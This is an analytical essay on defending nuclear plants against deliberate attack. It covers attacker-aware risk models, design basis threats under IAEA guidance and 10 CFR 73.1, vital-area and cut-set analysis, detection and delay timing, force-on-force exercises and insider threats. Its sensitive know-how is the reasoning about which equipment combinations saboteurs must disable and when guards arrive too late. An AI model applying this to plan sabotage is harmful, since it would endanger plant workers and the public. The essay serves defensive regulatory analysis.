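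A defender in Ezell and colleagues' tradition might reply that we can assign probabilities to the columns too. If the first and last columns were the only alternatives, guarding B would be better on average if the defender were at least 77% sure that the attacker could learn nothing useful. This is a fair reply where the defender has grounds for that confidence, perhaps because the attacker has no way to rehearse. Without such grounds, that confidence is just another guess about what the attacker knows, and wrongly assuming that the attacker can learn nothing does much more harm than wrongly assuming the opposite.

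The loss also depends on which plan an attacker would choose after finding that both worked, which the defender is unlikely to know. If the attacker chose B instead of A, guarding B would lead to 180,000 deaths rather than 342,000. Splitting the budget would lead to 144,000 deaths either way, so a defender who splits it does not need to know which plan the attacker prefers.

Brown and Cox also say that the risk in their example is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, since only then might he decide not to attack. The figures in the table support this only for a defender who guards A, and guarding A is riskier than guarding B in every column. For a defender who guards B, the risk is highest when the attacker can research both plans. For one who splits the budget, the risk in that case is higher than when the attacker learns nothing useful, and the same as in the remaining case.

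The mistake seems to come from counting attacks instead of losses. The informed attacker attacks less often, but he calls off only the attacks that would have failed, and in this example a failed attack does no harm. If failed attacks also killed people, better information for the attacker might reduce the risk. Brown and Cox's related point about deterrence is still valid, because a defender may be able to prevent an attack by convincing the attacker that it will not work, which is impossible with a pump.

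### Searching for one gap

Neither plan works more than 60% of the time, but the informed attacker in the last column finds a working plan 72% of the time because he has two chances. This advantage grows quickly with the number of places he can look.

Suppose a system has 50 possible gaps in its defences, and each has an independent 2% chance of being exploitable. A random fault that strikes one of them has a 2% chance of getting through. The chance that none of the 50 is exploitable is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so an attacker who can check them all has a 64% chance of finding at least one way in. To reduce that to 5%, the defender would have to cut the chance at each gap from 2% to about 0.1%.

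Wrongly assuming independence makes a set of backup pumps look safer than it is, but it makes this system look more dangerous than it is, because an attacker needs only one gap. If the 50 gaps had a single shared cause, so that either all or none were exploitable, the attacker's chance would be only 2%. The real figure for most systems presumably lies between 2% and 64%.

The attacker's chance of success also depends on how much he can search. If he has time to check only ten of the independent gaps, he has an 18% chance of finding a way in. Limiting his search can therefore be as useful as repairing the gaps, particularly if the defender does not know where they are.

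### Modelling the attacker's choice

Cox recommended two-level optimisation, in which the attacker's choice is an output of the model. For each available defence, the model calculates the attacker's best response. The defender then picks the defence that does best against the response it provokes. This addresses self-defeating estimates because the model already includes the attacker's reaction to the plan.

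One of the National Research Council committee's proposals in 2008 added a third level for what the defender does after the attack. Gregory Parnell, Christopher Smith and Frederick Moxley published a three-level model in 2010, using bioterrorism as their example. In their model the defender invests, the attacker chooses an attack after seeing the investments, and the defender responds with whatever is available. Chance affects whether the attack succeeds and whether the defender detects it early, but the attacker's choice of attack depends on the defender's investments. They used made-up data, so the paper shows how to calculate the risk but doesn't estimate its actual size.

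In a *Stackelberg game*, one side commits first and the other responds. In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program based on this idea, called ARMOR, to set the times and places of vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. The program chooses them at random, with higher probabilities for places where an attack would do more harm. Someone who watches the airport for a month can learn these probabilities but can't tell where the dogs will be the next day.

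Suppose an airport has two terminals and one patrol. An attack does 3 units of damage at the large terminal and 1 unit at the small one, unless the patrol is there to stop it. If the patrol always guards the large terminal, the attacker goes to the small one and does 1 unit of damage. If it divides its time equally, the attacker goes to the large terminal and does 1.5 units on average. The patrol does best by choosing its terminal at random, with a three-quarters chance of guarding the large one. The average damage is then 0.75 units at either terminal, even if the attacker knows the odds.

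This plan requires the defender to know only the damage to the airport. A defender who also knows the attacker's aims can do better. Suppose the small terminal is worth three times as much to the attacker as the large one, perhaps because of an airline that uses it. The patrol can then spend just under three-quarters of its time at the small terminal. He will still prefer to attack there, and the average damage falls to about 0.25 units. But if the defender is wrong and the attacker cares about damage after all, he will go to the large terminal and do about 2.25 units, three times as much as under the cautious plan. A defence that relies more heavily on a theory of the attacker's aims loses more when the theory is wrong.

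Standard game theory often assumes that each side knows the other's aims and options, and knows that the other knows them. *Adversarial risk analysis* drops this assumption. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes the method as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis. The defender assigns a probability to each of several possible versions of the attacker, with different aims and beliefs, then works out what each version would do to get a probability for every attack.

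This partly reconciles the two sides of the dispute. Expert judgment is still used, as Ezell and colleagues wanted, but the experts judge what the attacker wants and knows, and the model calculates what he will do. The National Research Council's 2010 review likewise recommended game theory, attacker-defender models or methods that update the probabilities as new observations arrive. All of these methods still need information about the attacker. If the defender has left out the type of attacker who appears, or does not know of a plan the attacker has discovered, the calculation will be wrong however carefully the rest is done.

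### Reaching agreement despite a liar

Some problems can be handled without a theory of what the opponent wants. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease asked how a group of computers can agree when some of them may send false messages. They described the computers as generals around a besieged city. A commander orders his lieutenants to attack or retreat, and the lieutenants can then send messages to one another. All the loyal lieutenants must take the same action, and if the commander is loyal, they must do what he ordered.

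This is impossible with three participants if one of them may lie. Suppose a lieutenant receives the order to attack, but the other lieutenant reports an order to retreat. Either the commander sent different orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and the first cannot tell which. He has to obey the order he received, because the commander may be loyal. But if the commander is the liar, the other lieutenant really did receive an order to retreat and will obey it for the same reason, so the two loyal lieutenants will do different things.

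A fourth participant solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell one another what order they received, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant is lying, each loyal one still has two true reports against one false one. If the commander is lying, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they see the same three reports and reach the same decision. In general, agreement despite *m* liars takes at least 3*m* + 1 participants. If a faulty participant could only fall silent, three would be enough to cope with one. Three are also enough if everyone uses signatures that nobody can forge, because a lieutenant can then prove what the commander told him.

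The proof does not depend on how likely anyone is to lie, or why. It covers every message the liar could send, including the most damaging one, so neither a random fault nor a clever saboteur can break the agreement. But it assumes that there is only one liar, and that he cannot interfere with messages between the others or pretend to be someone else. Four computers running the same software may violate the assumption of a single liar, since an attacker who finds a flaw in one of them has found it in all four.

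## How a design basis threat is written

A government that writes a design basis threat (DBT) for its nuclear plants has to decide how many adversaries to assume and what they can do, using incomplete intelligence about real people. In the Byzantine generals problem, Lamport, Shostak and Pease could stipulate how many participants lie and what the liars can do.

The IAEA's 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, divides writing a design basis threat into five tasks. Officials screen the possible adversaries, collate their attributes, adjust them for policy, tailor them to particular sites and finalise the document. The guide does not bind governments, though the IAEA says many use it.

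A design basis threat is drawn from a national threat assessment, which intelligence agencies, police, the armed forces and the nuclear regulator compile together. The assessment covers each adversary's motives, numbers, weapons, money, computer skills and willingness to die, among other things. The IAEA wants it to include credible capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, because a defence built only for known threats may fail against later ones.

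### Choosing the adversaries

Officials begin screening by identifying the places where theft or sabotage could have unacceptable radiological consequences. They then ask which adversaries could cause those consequences.

A hypothetical country's threat assessment describes three groups. Thieves with bolt cutters steal copper cable from industrial sites. Insurgents with military weapons have attacked police stations but never a power plant. Hackers have broken into factory control systems to extort money.

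Officials may drop the thieves from the DBT if people with bolt cutters could not cause a serious release of radioactivity, but not on the grounds that the plant's fence would keep them out. The IAEA tells officials to ignore existing security measures when they judge what an adversary can do, and calls this a deliberately conservative assumption. If officials left the thieves out because of the fence, the DBT would include no one the fence was needed to stop, and the operator could take it down and still comply.

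The insurgents are a harder case because they have the capability but no known wish to attack a nuclear plant. The guide allows officials to drop an adversary who lacks both motivation and intention, but urges caution if that adversary is highly capable. Officials should consider whether the consequences of an attack would serve the group's motives, and how reliable their own information is. Insurgents who hope to govern the region have a reason not to contaminate it. This is a good argument for leaving them out only if officials have solid evidence of that hope, not just an old manifesto. Either way, officials should record their reasons and reconsider the group if new information undermines those reasons.

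Doubt about an adversary's intentions can also be a reason to write a DBT. The IAEA recommends that States consider one for the material and facilities that could do the most harm. For less dangerous ones, the regulator can use a simpler *representative threat statement* to draw up a fixed list of security measures, which operators install without seeing any threat information. Even for these, the IAEA suggests considering a full DBT if an adversary is known to intend an attack, if a highly capable adversary's intentions are unknown, or if the information is too uncertain.

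Officials can write a DBT without knowing the probability of sabotage, which Rasmussen's team could not estimate, because the document describes the attackers and not how likely they are to come. But a DBT cannot show how much risk remains once the plant meets it, or whether the money spent on guards would have saved more lives if spent on pumps.

### Making the attacker believable

In the second task, officials sort the remaining adversaries into types and describe each type. They may use labels such as "terrorists" or "criminals", but the attributes define the type. The attributes must be a combination that could realistically occur, so officials should not just take the most extreme value of each one.

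Suppose the insurgents can send 30 fighters who know little about computers, while there are only three hackers, who have never fired a gun. Combining each group's greatest strengths would produce 30 trained fighters who are also experts in industrial control systems. Such a force may not exist, and an operator who had to prepare for it might waste a lot of money. But the insurgents might hire the hackers. The guide tells operators to consider attacks that combine physical force with computer intrusion, and collusion between outsiders and insiders. Officials therefore need to know what each group can do alone and who might work with whom.

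The third task is to account for policy. Officials may assume a stronger attacker than the intelligence describes, in case the information is wrong or the threat grows over time. They may also weigh the cost of protection against its benefit, and compare it with the cost of protecting other dangerous things, such as explosives and chemicals. They may consider public confidence and the concerns of neighbouring countries too. The IAEA expects most of these considerations to raise the attacker's assumed capabilities, but says that weighing costs and benefits might lower them.

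Tailoring then fits the description to a type of facility or a particular site. For example, a plant beside a navigable river may need to prepare for an attack by boat, and one near the insurgents' stronghold may face a local threat. For a new plant, the State may choose to assume stronger attackers than it currently sees, because upgrading the defences of a working plant can be expensive.

Finally, officials invite comments from other authorities and affected parties, including operators. One authority takes the final decision and is responsible for it.

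The IAEA guide ends with a model DBT, a form with one column for armed attackers and another for unarmed ones. Its main rows are:

| Attribute | What officials enter |
|---|---|
| Action | Theft, sabotage or both |
| Number of attackers | A number |
| Funding | Low or high |
| Insider support | Active or passive, violent or non-violent |
| Tactics | Stealth, force or both |
| Planning skills | For example, ability to plan a diversion or attack in several small groups |
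| Willingness to kill and to die | Yes or no for each |
| Pathway | Air, road, rail, water or underground |
| Weapons and explosives | Types of weapon; type and quantity of explosives |
| Software tools | Standard tools, malicious software or tools of their own making |
| Computer expertise | For example, deceiving staff or knowledge of process control |
| Influence over suppliers | Yes or no |
| Persistence | Long-term effort, repeated attacks or both |

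The form's existing rows would cover AI tools that help human attackers. A tool that wrote malicious software for people who could not write it themselves would raise the entries for software tools and computer expertise, and one that helped attackers understand a plant's layout might raise the entry for planning skills. Officials might have to revise the entries more often.

The rows describe attackers, and each operator works with the regulator to develop attack scenarios for its own site from these attributes. They estimate the attackers' routes, how long each barrier would delay them and how likely the sensors are to detect them. Specifying the attackers partly solves the problem of the sequences that accident analysts leave out, because the officials who write a DBT do not have to foresee every attack. But if they leave out a capability that real attackers have, the scenarios will leave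 it out too.

### The American rule

The NRC has had a DBT in its regulations since 1979. The current text is section 73.1 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1). It describes two threats, one for sabotage and one for the theft of large quantities of strategic nuclear material, such as plutonium. The two are almost identical, but power reactors must defend only against sabotage.

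According to the eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, the government's online copy of the section as of July 2026, the attackers are well-trained and dedicated people, "willing to kill or be killed". They may have military skills, and they know enough to find the equipment or locations they need for a successful attack. They carry suitable weapons, which include silenced automatic weapons with long-range accuracy, as well as explosives and incapacitating agents. They can use vehicles on land and water. They may attack openly, by stealth or by deception, and in any of four formations:

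- one group through one entry point
- several groups through several entry points
- a mixture of groups and individuals through several entry points
- individuals through separate entry points.

The attackers also have knowledgeable help from inside. An insider may be passive and only provide information, or may be active and disable alarms or even join in the violence. The rule separately lists an internal threat, vehicle bombs on land and water, and a cyber attack. Either kind of vehicle bomb may accompany an assault.

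Much of this wording dates from the years after 11 September 2001. The NRC tightened the DBT by order in April 2003. In 2005, Congress told the NRC to revise the regulation and to consider twelve factors, including suicide attacks, large explosives and help from several employees. The resulting rule, *Design Basis Threat* (2007), added cyber attacks, waterborne bombs and attacks by several groups to the sabotage threat. It also made explicit that attackers were willing to die, which the NRC had assumed since its first DBTs.

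Small changes in wording mattered because operators build their defences to match the text. The draft described a force "capable of operating as one or more teams", and commenters objected that an operator could read "or" as permission to prepare for a single team. The NRC did not necessarily agree, but the final rule requires a defence against "each" of the four formations. The old rule listed weapons "up to and including" certain kinds, which made those kinds the upper limit. The new rule uses only "including", so the weapons it names are examples.

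The rule does not give the number of attackers, which is secret, but the NRC has described how it chose the figure. Its staff compared the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks over several years, and kept the few unusually large groups in the data. They also studied terrorists' training manuals and the few attacks on protected facilities. These additional sources were important because most of the hundreds of attacks were presumably on easier targets, which may have required fewer attackers.

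Even counting past attackers required judgement. Some commenters wanted operators to defend against 19 attackers, the number who took part on 11 September. The NRC replied that one official report had described the attacks as four separate hijackings and another as a single act by four teams. If the hijackings were counted separately, the largest group had five members. The NRC used both descriptions in its analysis but did not disclose the figure it reached.

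### Where the operator's duty ends

The IAEA asks the State to set an upper limit on the DBT, because an operator might have to prepare for a foreign army if capability alone were enough to include an adversary. The operator is mainly responsible for stopping attackers below the limit, and the State is mainly responsible for the *beyond-design-basis* threats above it, though the operator may still help to resist the attack or limit the damage. The State chooses the limit by balancing cost, the effect on the plant's operation and other considerations.

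The NRC limits the design basis threat to the largest adversary against which a private security force can reasonably defend. The NRC bases this limit on the law, which reserves the most powerful weapons for soldiers and police. If Congress allowed private guards better weapons, the limit could rise.

This approach is in some tension with the rule about the copper thieves, under which officials may not leave out a weak attacker because the existing defences would stop him. Here they may leave out a strong attacker because the operator could not stop him. That is sensible only if someone else defends against him. If the State does not do its part, a plant that fully meets its DBT may still be vulnerable.

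For example, the NRC decided that fighting off an aircraft would take military weapons, such as ground-based missiles, and left this to the armed forces and the agencies responsible for aviation security. It ordered operators to prepare to limit the damage from a crash. Its studies of a limited number of plants found that an airliner was unlikely to both damage the reactor core and release radioactivity that affected public health.

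Of the 919 comments on the draft rule, about 820 asked the NRC to consider physical barriers against aircraft, such as a shield of steel beams and cables around the plant. The limits on private guards' weapons do not explain why an operator could not build such a shield. The NRC gave a different reason, which was that existing measures to limit the damage were sufficient. This may be right, but it is a judgement about how much protection the public needs rather than what a private force can do.

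An older rule, 10 CFR 50.13, deals with "enemies of the state". The NRC adopted it in 1967, amid fears that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida, to make clear that private operators did not have to defend against attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. Some commenters asked whether al-Qaeda was such an enemy. The NRC answered that the DBT does not depend on who the attackers are or who sponsors them. Attackers with greater capabilities than the DBT describes fall outside it, whether or not they are enemies of the state.

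Nuclear companies and their critics both asked for a clear boundary between the operator's duties and the government's. The NRC said a fixed boundary was "neither possible nor desirable", and preferred that the operator and the government plan their response together. It expects guards to keep fighting attackers who exceed the DBT, though they will gradually become less effective. This seems reasonable for guards who can call for help, but it makes it harder to say afterwards who should have stopped the attack.

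### Reviews and secrecy

A DBT goes out of date as attackers learn and acquire new equipment. The IAEA suggests starting a review at regular intervals, for example every 12 to 18 months. Officials should also consider a review after any event that changes the threat, anywhere in the world, even one that didn't involve nuclear material. A change in the law or in the use of a facility may prompt a review, and an operator can propose one. A review need not lead to a revision.

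Some threats may appear too quickly for this process. The IAEA recommends that authorities share urgent information with operators and agree in advance on extra security measures for each level of heightened threat. After the September 2001 attacks, the NRC ordered interim measures in February 2002 but did not issue a revised DBT until April 2003. The final regulation took effect four years later.

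The NRC has regularly reviewed threats since 1979. It keeps details such as specific weapons and ammunition in separate *adversary characteristics documents*, which only people with clearance and a need to know may read. It can update these documents without rewriting the regulation, as long as the changes stay within the published text.

Attackers who knew a DBT's exact figures could bring one more person or a bigger bomb than the guards had prepared for. The DBT would then be self-defeating in Brown and Cox's sense. The IAEA therefore advises States to protect a DBT as sensitive information.

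Secrecy also prevents the public from judging whether the assumed attackers are strong enough. Some commenters accused the NRC of making law in secret. The NRC replied that the published rule contained every legal requirement and the secret documents were only guidance. It had shown drafts of those documents to New Jersey, Illinois and the Nuclear Energy Institute. The NRC said they needed the drafts for planning, and that it received no private comments on the rule. But the institute represents the companies that would pay for the defences, and it could see details that their critics could not.

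### The dispute over cost

Defending against a stronger assumed attacker usually requires more guards and barriers, so operators have a financial interest in a weaker DBT. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the NRC's 2003 revision of the DBT in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006). It found the process generally logical. But NRC staff had changed some of their recommendations after hearing from the industry, which made it appear that they had considered what companies thought was feasible to defend against, not only the threat itself. NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence.

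Brian, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, was less restrained in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*. She called the report "shocking" and said it detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence" on the NRC. However, an appearance of influence does not prove influence, and people without access to the intelligence cannot check the NRC's explanation.

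Commenters on the 2007 rule also complained that the limit based on private guards was really about cost. The NRC denied this and said it had relied on threat assessments, its own experience and the legal limits on guards. It agreed that it could not legally consider economic factors when deciding what protection was adequate, and cited a court case that the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, had brought against it in the 1980s.

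The NRC qualified this denial by saying that it may consider the relative costs of different methods when it decides how operators should implement the rule, in the adversary characteristics documents and other guidance. It therefore excludes cost from the published description of the attackers but may consider it in documents that the public cannot read. The IAEA's guide openly lists cost among the reasons for adjusting a DBT. When an adjustment is open, people can at least ask how far officials lowered the DBT and why, although secrecy may prevent them from getting an answer.

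The dispute revived in June 2026, when the NRC proposed a broad revision of its security rules. President Trump had ordered the revision in May 2025 to reduce "unnecessary burdens" and respond to "credible risks". The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said when announcing the proposal that the existing rules reflected past threats and technologies. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, nearly all of them for the industry.

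Under the proposal, power reactors would still have to protect against sabotage by the attackers described in 10 CFR 73.1, but the NRC would change what the defence must achieve. "High assurance" of protection would become "reasonable assurance", which the NRC has regarded as equivalent since 2016. Operators must currently prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. The new goal would be to prevent a release of radioactivity that causes doses above set limits. Existing plants could meet this goal by continuing their current practices.

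Operators that chose the new approach would look for *achievable target sets*. Roughly, these are combinations of equipment and other protections that the DBT's attackers could defeat, and whose loss would lead irreversibly to a release above the dose limits. They resemble the cut sets of accident analysis, but they consist of items that attackers could disable rather than items that might fail by chance. An operator that could show, without relying on guards or on action by its staff, that it had no such sets would be exempt from most of the physical protection rules for reactors. The NRC expects the alternatives in its proposal to suit mainly new designs with security built in.

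In UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, said the "clear objective" of the proposed changes was to save reactor owners money. UCS warned that guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than the Three Mile Island accident did, and that owners could replace their armed responders with local police. But it welcomed stricter protection for some nuclear fuels that might be useful in weapons.

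The NRC maintains that security programmes would still have to detect, assess, intercept and neutralise threats. A rule can be both cheaper and safe enough, so the size of the savings does not show whether this one is adequate. But UCS's objection would still apply even if the NRC had described the attackers perfectly, because a regulator can leave the DBT unchanged and still weaken protection by accepting more damage from the same attack.

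## How a nuclear site shows that it can defeat the assumed attacker

Once the DBT is written, the operator has to show that its site could stop the attackers described in it. The operator first works out on paper which equipment the attackers would have to disable and whether guards would reach them in time. In the United States, a team of mock attackers then tries to get past the site's real defences. Both methods are better at testing defences against outsiders than against the plant's own staff.

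### Finding the vital areas

Security analysts can reuse much of the safety engineers' work. The IAEA's *Identification and Categorization of Sabotage Targets, and Identification of Vital Areas* (2024) recommends starting with the initiating events and fault trees that a plant already has. The trees keep much the same structure, but analysts ask whether the attacker could make a pump fail rather than how often it fails.

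Take a reactor with two cooling trains, or duplicate sets of equipment, each consisting of a pump and a power supply. Either train can cool the reactor, so an attacker has to disable one item in each. That gives four minimal cut sets:

- pump A and pump B
- pump A and power supply B
- power supply A and pump B
- power supply A and power supply B.

If each item fails once in 100 demands, a safety engineer would put the chance of losing both trains at about 4 in 10,000. A security analyst does not use these figures, because someone who can reach both pumps can disable them on purpose.

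Every cut set includes either the pump or the power supply from train A. Protecting both therefore blocks all four cut sets, even if the attacker disables all of train B. Protecting only the two pumps is not enough, because he can still disable the two power supplies.

If both trains need the same control cabinet, that cabinet is a cut set by itself, so the operator must protect it as well as whichever train it chooses to defend. A cabinet that fails by chance only once in a million demands hardly changes the safety engineer's estimate, but it may be the best target in the building for a saboteur.

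Guards protect rooms rather than individual pumps, so the analyst next replaces each item with the places from which an attacker could disable it. If pump A and power supply B share a room, one break-in is enough to disable both. The analyst then looks for a set of places that includes at least one from every dangerous combination, and the places in this set become the *vital areas*. In an IAEA example, an invented plant has five trains and ten components, and protecting two rooms is enough. The plant has six possible sets of vital areas, and the operator can choose among them by cost, ease of protection and effect on normal and emergency work.

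The analyst also has to include some events that safety engineers left out. A safety analysis may omit the loss of every redundant train at once because it is so unlikely to happen by chance, but one explosion or a few coordinated acts could cause it. The IAEA recommends assuming that the plant has lost its outside power supply, since attackers can cut it without entering the site. The analyst can't count on a mobile pump until someone has installed and started it, which may be difficult while attackers are still around.

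Analysts first list everything that could cause an unacceptable release, then remove the acts that the DBT's attackers could not carry out. If the government later assumes stronger attackers, the original list is still valid, and the analysts only have to repeat the second step.

Protecting train A is enough only while train A is working. If technicians have taken pump A apart, an attacker needs to disable only train B, which may have no special protection. The IAEA therefore asks analysts to allow for maintenance and other outages. A random fault would rarely coincide with an outage, but Brown and Cox's patient attacker would wait for one. The list of initiating events can also be incomplete. The IAEA suggests four ways of compiling it, including reviewing similar plants and reasoning backwards from a release, and recommends using all four to reduce the chance of a gap.

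### Reaching the attacker in time

A vital area is harder to enter than other rooms, but not impossible, so analysts estimate how often the defences would fail. A standard formula, long taught at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, is

R = P_A × (1 − P_E) × C.

This is the homeland security formula again, with P_A as the threat, 1 − P_E as the vulnerability and C as the consequence. P_E is the effectiveness of the protection system, meaning the probability that it stops an attack. It has two parts:

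P_E = P_I × P_N.

P_I is the probability that guards reach the attackers before they finish, which is called *interruption*. P_N is the probability that guards who arrive in time defeat the attackers, which is called *neutralisation*.

If guards interrupt 90% of attacks and win 80% of the fights that follow, P_E is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and the other 28% of attacks succeed. Analysts often have no good estimate of P_A, the probability of an attack, which is the same difficulty that kept sabotage out of the *Reactor Safety Study*. They set it to 1 instead, and the risk is then 28% of the consequence. Because this figure leaves out how likely an attack is, it can help an operator choose between two fences, but not between a fence and a better pump.

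Setting P_A to 1 avoids guessing whether the attacker will come, but P_E still depends on which route he takes. If P_E is 0.9 at the main gate and 0.72 along the river, an attacker who knows this will choose the river. According to *Vulnerability Assessments*, an introductory British guide from the National Nuclear Laboratory and Global Nuclear Security Partners, assessors usually start with the possible routes and look for the weakest.

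The guide also warns assessors not to assume that an adversary will act rationally or obey safety rules. An attacker willing to die may go through a room that is too radioactive for staff to cross.

P_I depends mostly on timing. Suppose attackers need ten minutes to get from the fence to the pump room and finish their sabotage, and guards need five minutes to respond to an alarm. An alarm at the fence leaves the guards ten minutes, and one at the building's outer door leaves six. An alarm inside the pump room leaves only two, so the guards would arrive three minutes too late. If the sensors at the fence and the outer door each detect 70% of intruders, independently of each other, P_I is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91%. The pump room sensor doesn't raise P_I, even if it detects every intruder.

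Delay is useful only after detection. A wall that takes an hour to cut through gives little protection if nobody notices the cutting, because the attackers can take as long as they need. It is therefore better to put sensors on the outside and strong barriers further in. The operator could also make the pump room sensor useful by enclosing the pump in a cage that takes four minutes to open. An alarm in that room would then leave the guards six minutes.

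The figure of 91% depends on the sensors missing intruders independently. Attackers who know how to get past one sensor may get past the other in the same way, and the American DBT includes help from a knowledgeable insider. P_I could then be close to zero even though both sensors work perfectly.

### Mock attacks

It is harder to calculate who would win a gunfight than to time how long a door resists a drill, so the NRC has staged *force-on-force exercises* since 1991 (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026). Since 2005, the law has required them at each nuclear power plant at least once every three years.

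The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the agency used mock attacks to test plant security in 2025. Inspectors toured the site, studied the guards' positions and used a model of the plant to talk through possible attacks. With help from serving members of US Special Operations Command, they wrote scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses. A mock attacking force then tried to reach a complete *target set* and simulate its destruction. A target set is a minimal combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose spent fuel. A separate shift of guards protected the plant during the exercise.

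The NRC grades an exercise *effective* if the operator carries out its protective strategy properly. The grade is *marginal* if the guards save the target set as a whole but the attackers destroy part of it first, and *ineffective* if the operator does not show that it can carry out its strategy effectively. An exercise is *indeterminate* if something distorts the result. This can happen even when the guards win, if they use tactics that are not part of the site's strategy.

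The plants' record has improved considerably since the 1990s, though the available figures count different things:

| Period | Tests | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s programme, up to 1998 | 57 plants | 27 plants where the attackers achieved a simulated meltdown |
| 2012 | 23 inspections | 1 exercise in which the attackers destroyed or damaged a complete target set |
| 2025 | 33 exercises in 18 inspections | 2 ineffective exercises and 1 marginal one |

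The figures for the 1990s come from *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* by Lyman (2026), a critic of the NRC. He puts the failure rate at 47%, even though owners had strengthened their security before the tests, but he agrees that plants have done much better since then. The figures for 2012 come from the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*.

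In 2025, 2 of 33 exercises (6%) were ineffective. If every exercise had a 6% chance of failure, about 12% of plants would fail at least one of their two exercises, so the failure rate is higher for plants than for exercises. The sample is also small, so two failures would not be surprising if the true rate per exercise were as low as 1% or as high as 20%.

From 2018 to 2025, the NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises and rated the resulting findings "green", its lowest level of significance. A green finding requires no further action from the NRC once the operator has corrected the problem. The NRC is presumably grading the deficiency inspectors found rather than the disaster the mock attackers simulated. But the details are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the grades are reasonable.

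### Realism and independence

Guards do not know the scenario in advance, but they know that a mock attack will come within a period of several hours, so the exercise is a poor test of whether they stay awake on an ordinary night. In 2007, local television showed video of inattentive guards at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and NRC inspectors confirmed several such lapses. The NRC later concluded that the lapses had not significantly degraded the plant's security.

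The exercises are artificial in other ways. Participants use blanks and lasers, and simulate explosions and breaching barriers. This may make the attackers' task easier or harder. Real attackers might also know less about the site than inspectors who have toured it.

The choice of attackers has caused more controversy. In the 1990s, the NRC provided them. From late 2004, it required the industry to train an attacking force of guards from many plants. The industry chose Wackenhut, which also guarded many of the plants, to manage this force. The GAO said this raised questions about the force's independence, and noted that Wackenhut had been accused of cheating in exercises for the Department of Energy. The Congressional Research Service reports that the NRC considered the force credible and well trained, and barred guards from attacking their own plants. That rule would not prevent a guard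 from holding back when attacking another plant guarded by the same company.

The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), a memorandum of 2 April, approved a larger role for operators in writing test scenarios and a new way of describing results that focuses on learning and correcting weaknesses. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will observe a single operator-run exercise. Operators may then have to do without the laser equipment and mock attackers that the NRC provides. The commissioners also chose one exercise per inspection, although NRC staff had recommended two.

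The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* defends the wider overhaul of security inspections that includes these changes. It cites 25 years of experience and says that the new programme will keep the same basic goals with about half the resources.

Lyman calls the change legally dubious, because Congress passed a law in 2005 requiring the NRC to run exercises. He points out that the industry had proposed something similar before September 2001. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests in the 1990s, objected at the time that the NRC would only be approving whatever the industry thought it could afford.

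The NRC responds that conflicts of interest will matter much less once the exercises are for training and are no longer pass-or-fail tests, according to Habertürk's *ABD’de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*, a Turkish news report. This is partly right, since an operator has less reason to rig an exercise it cannot fail. But the NRC commissioners also told staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines significantly, so operators will still have a reason to look good. An exercise designed for training also gives the public less evidence that the plant could defeat a real attack.

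That evidence may soon matter more, because the NRC proposed revising its security rules in June 2026 to replace many detailed requirements with performance-based ones. An inspector can check a required fence by looking at it, but without an independent test it is much harder to check that a site can stop the attackers.

Inspection results are already hard to interpret. Security findings fell by 48% in 2025, while inspections fell by only 10%, from 180 to 162. The NRC attributes the drop largely to fewer findings in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, but also to its move towards inspections that focus on risk and performance. In June 2025, it told inspectors to examine only the minimum required sample unless a plant's performance was deficient, so the drop may reflect either better security or less examination.

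### Insiders

A technician with a valid pass does not set off the alarm at the fence. Barriers do not delay him, and the guards have no reason to respond, so for an insider P_I may be close to zero unless the operator adds other measures. The IAEA's guide *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* lists the insider's advantages as access, authority and knowledge. The technician can enter the pump room, a supervisor can order someone to switch off an alarm, and an engineer may know which items form a cut set. An insider can also spread sabotage over several months, and a colleague who finds one closed valve may take it for a mistake.

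Operators try to exclude dangerous people by vetting them. American rules adopted in 2009 require more rigorous psychological assessments and observation of employees' behaviour. Plants test workers for drugs and alcohol under rules that the NRC's proposal would also revise.

Vetting is difficult because saboteurs are rare. If one employee in 10,000 is a saboteur, a check that catches 90% of saboteurs and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag about 100 innocent people for each saboteur it catches. The operator cannot dismiss everyone who is flagged, and a strict policy may encourage employees to hide their problems. People can also become dangerous after passing the check.

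The operator therefore also limits what any one employee can do. It can keep ordinary equipment out of vital areas, so that fewer people need to enter them, and restrict sensitive information to people who need it for their work. *Separation of duties* divides a task so that nobody has the authority to complete it alone, for example by having one person request a change to an alarm and another approve it. Under a *two-person rule*, nobody may be alone in a sensitive area, and each person must know enough about the work to notice if the other does something wrong.

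These rules can change which equipment the operator has to protect. In the plant with two cooling trains, protecting train A was enough to stop an outsider. But a technician who works on train A can disable it and then disable the unprotected train B. The operator could prevent this by protecting both trains and giving each its own crew, so that nobody has access to a whole cut set. Separate crews would not help with the shared cabinet, which is a cut set by itself, so the operator might use a two-person rule there instead.

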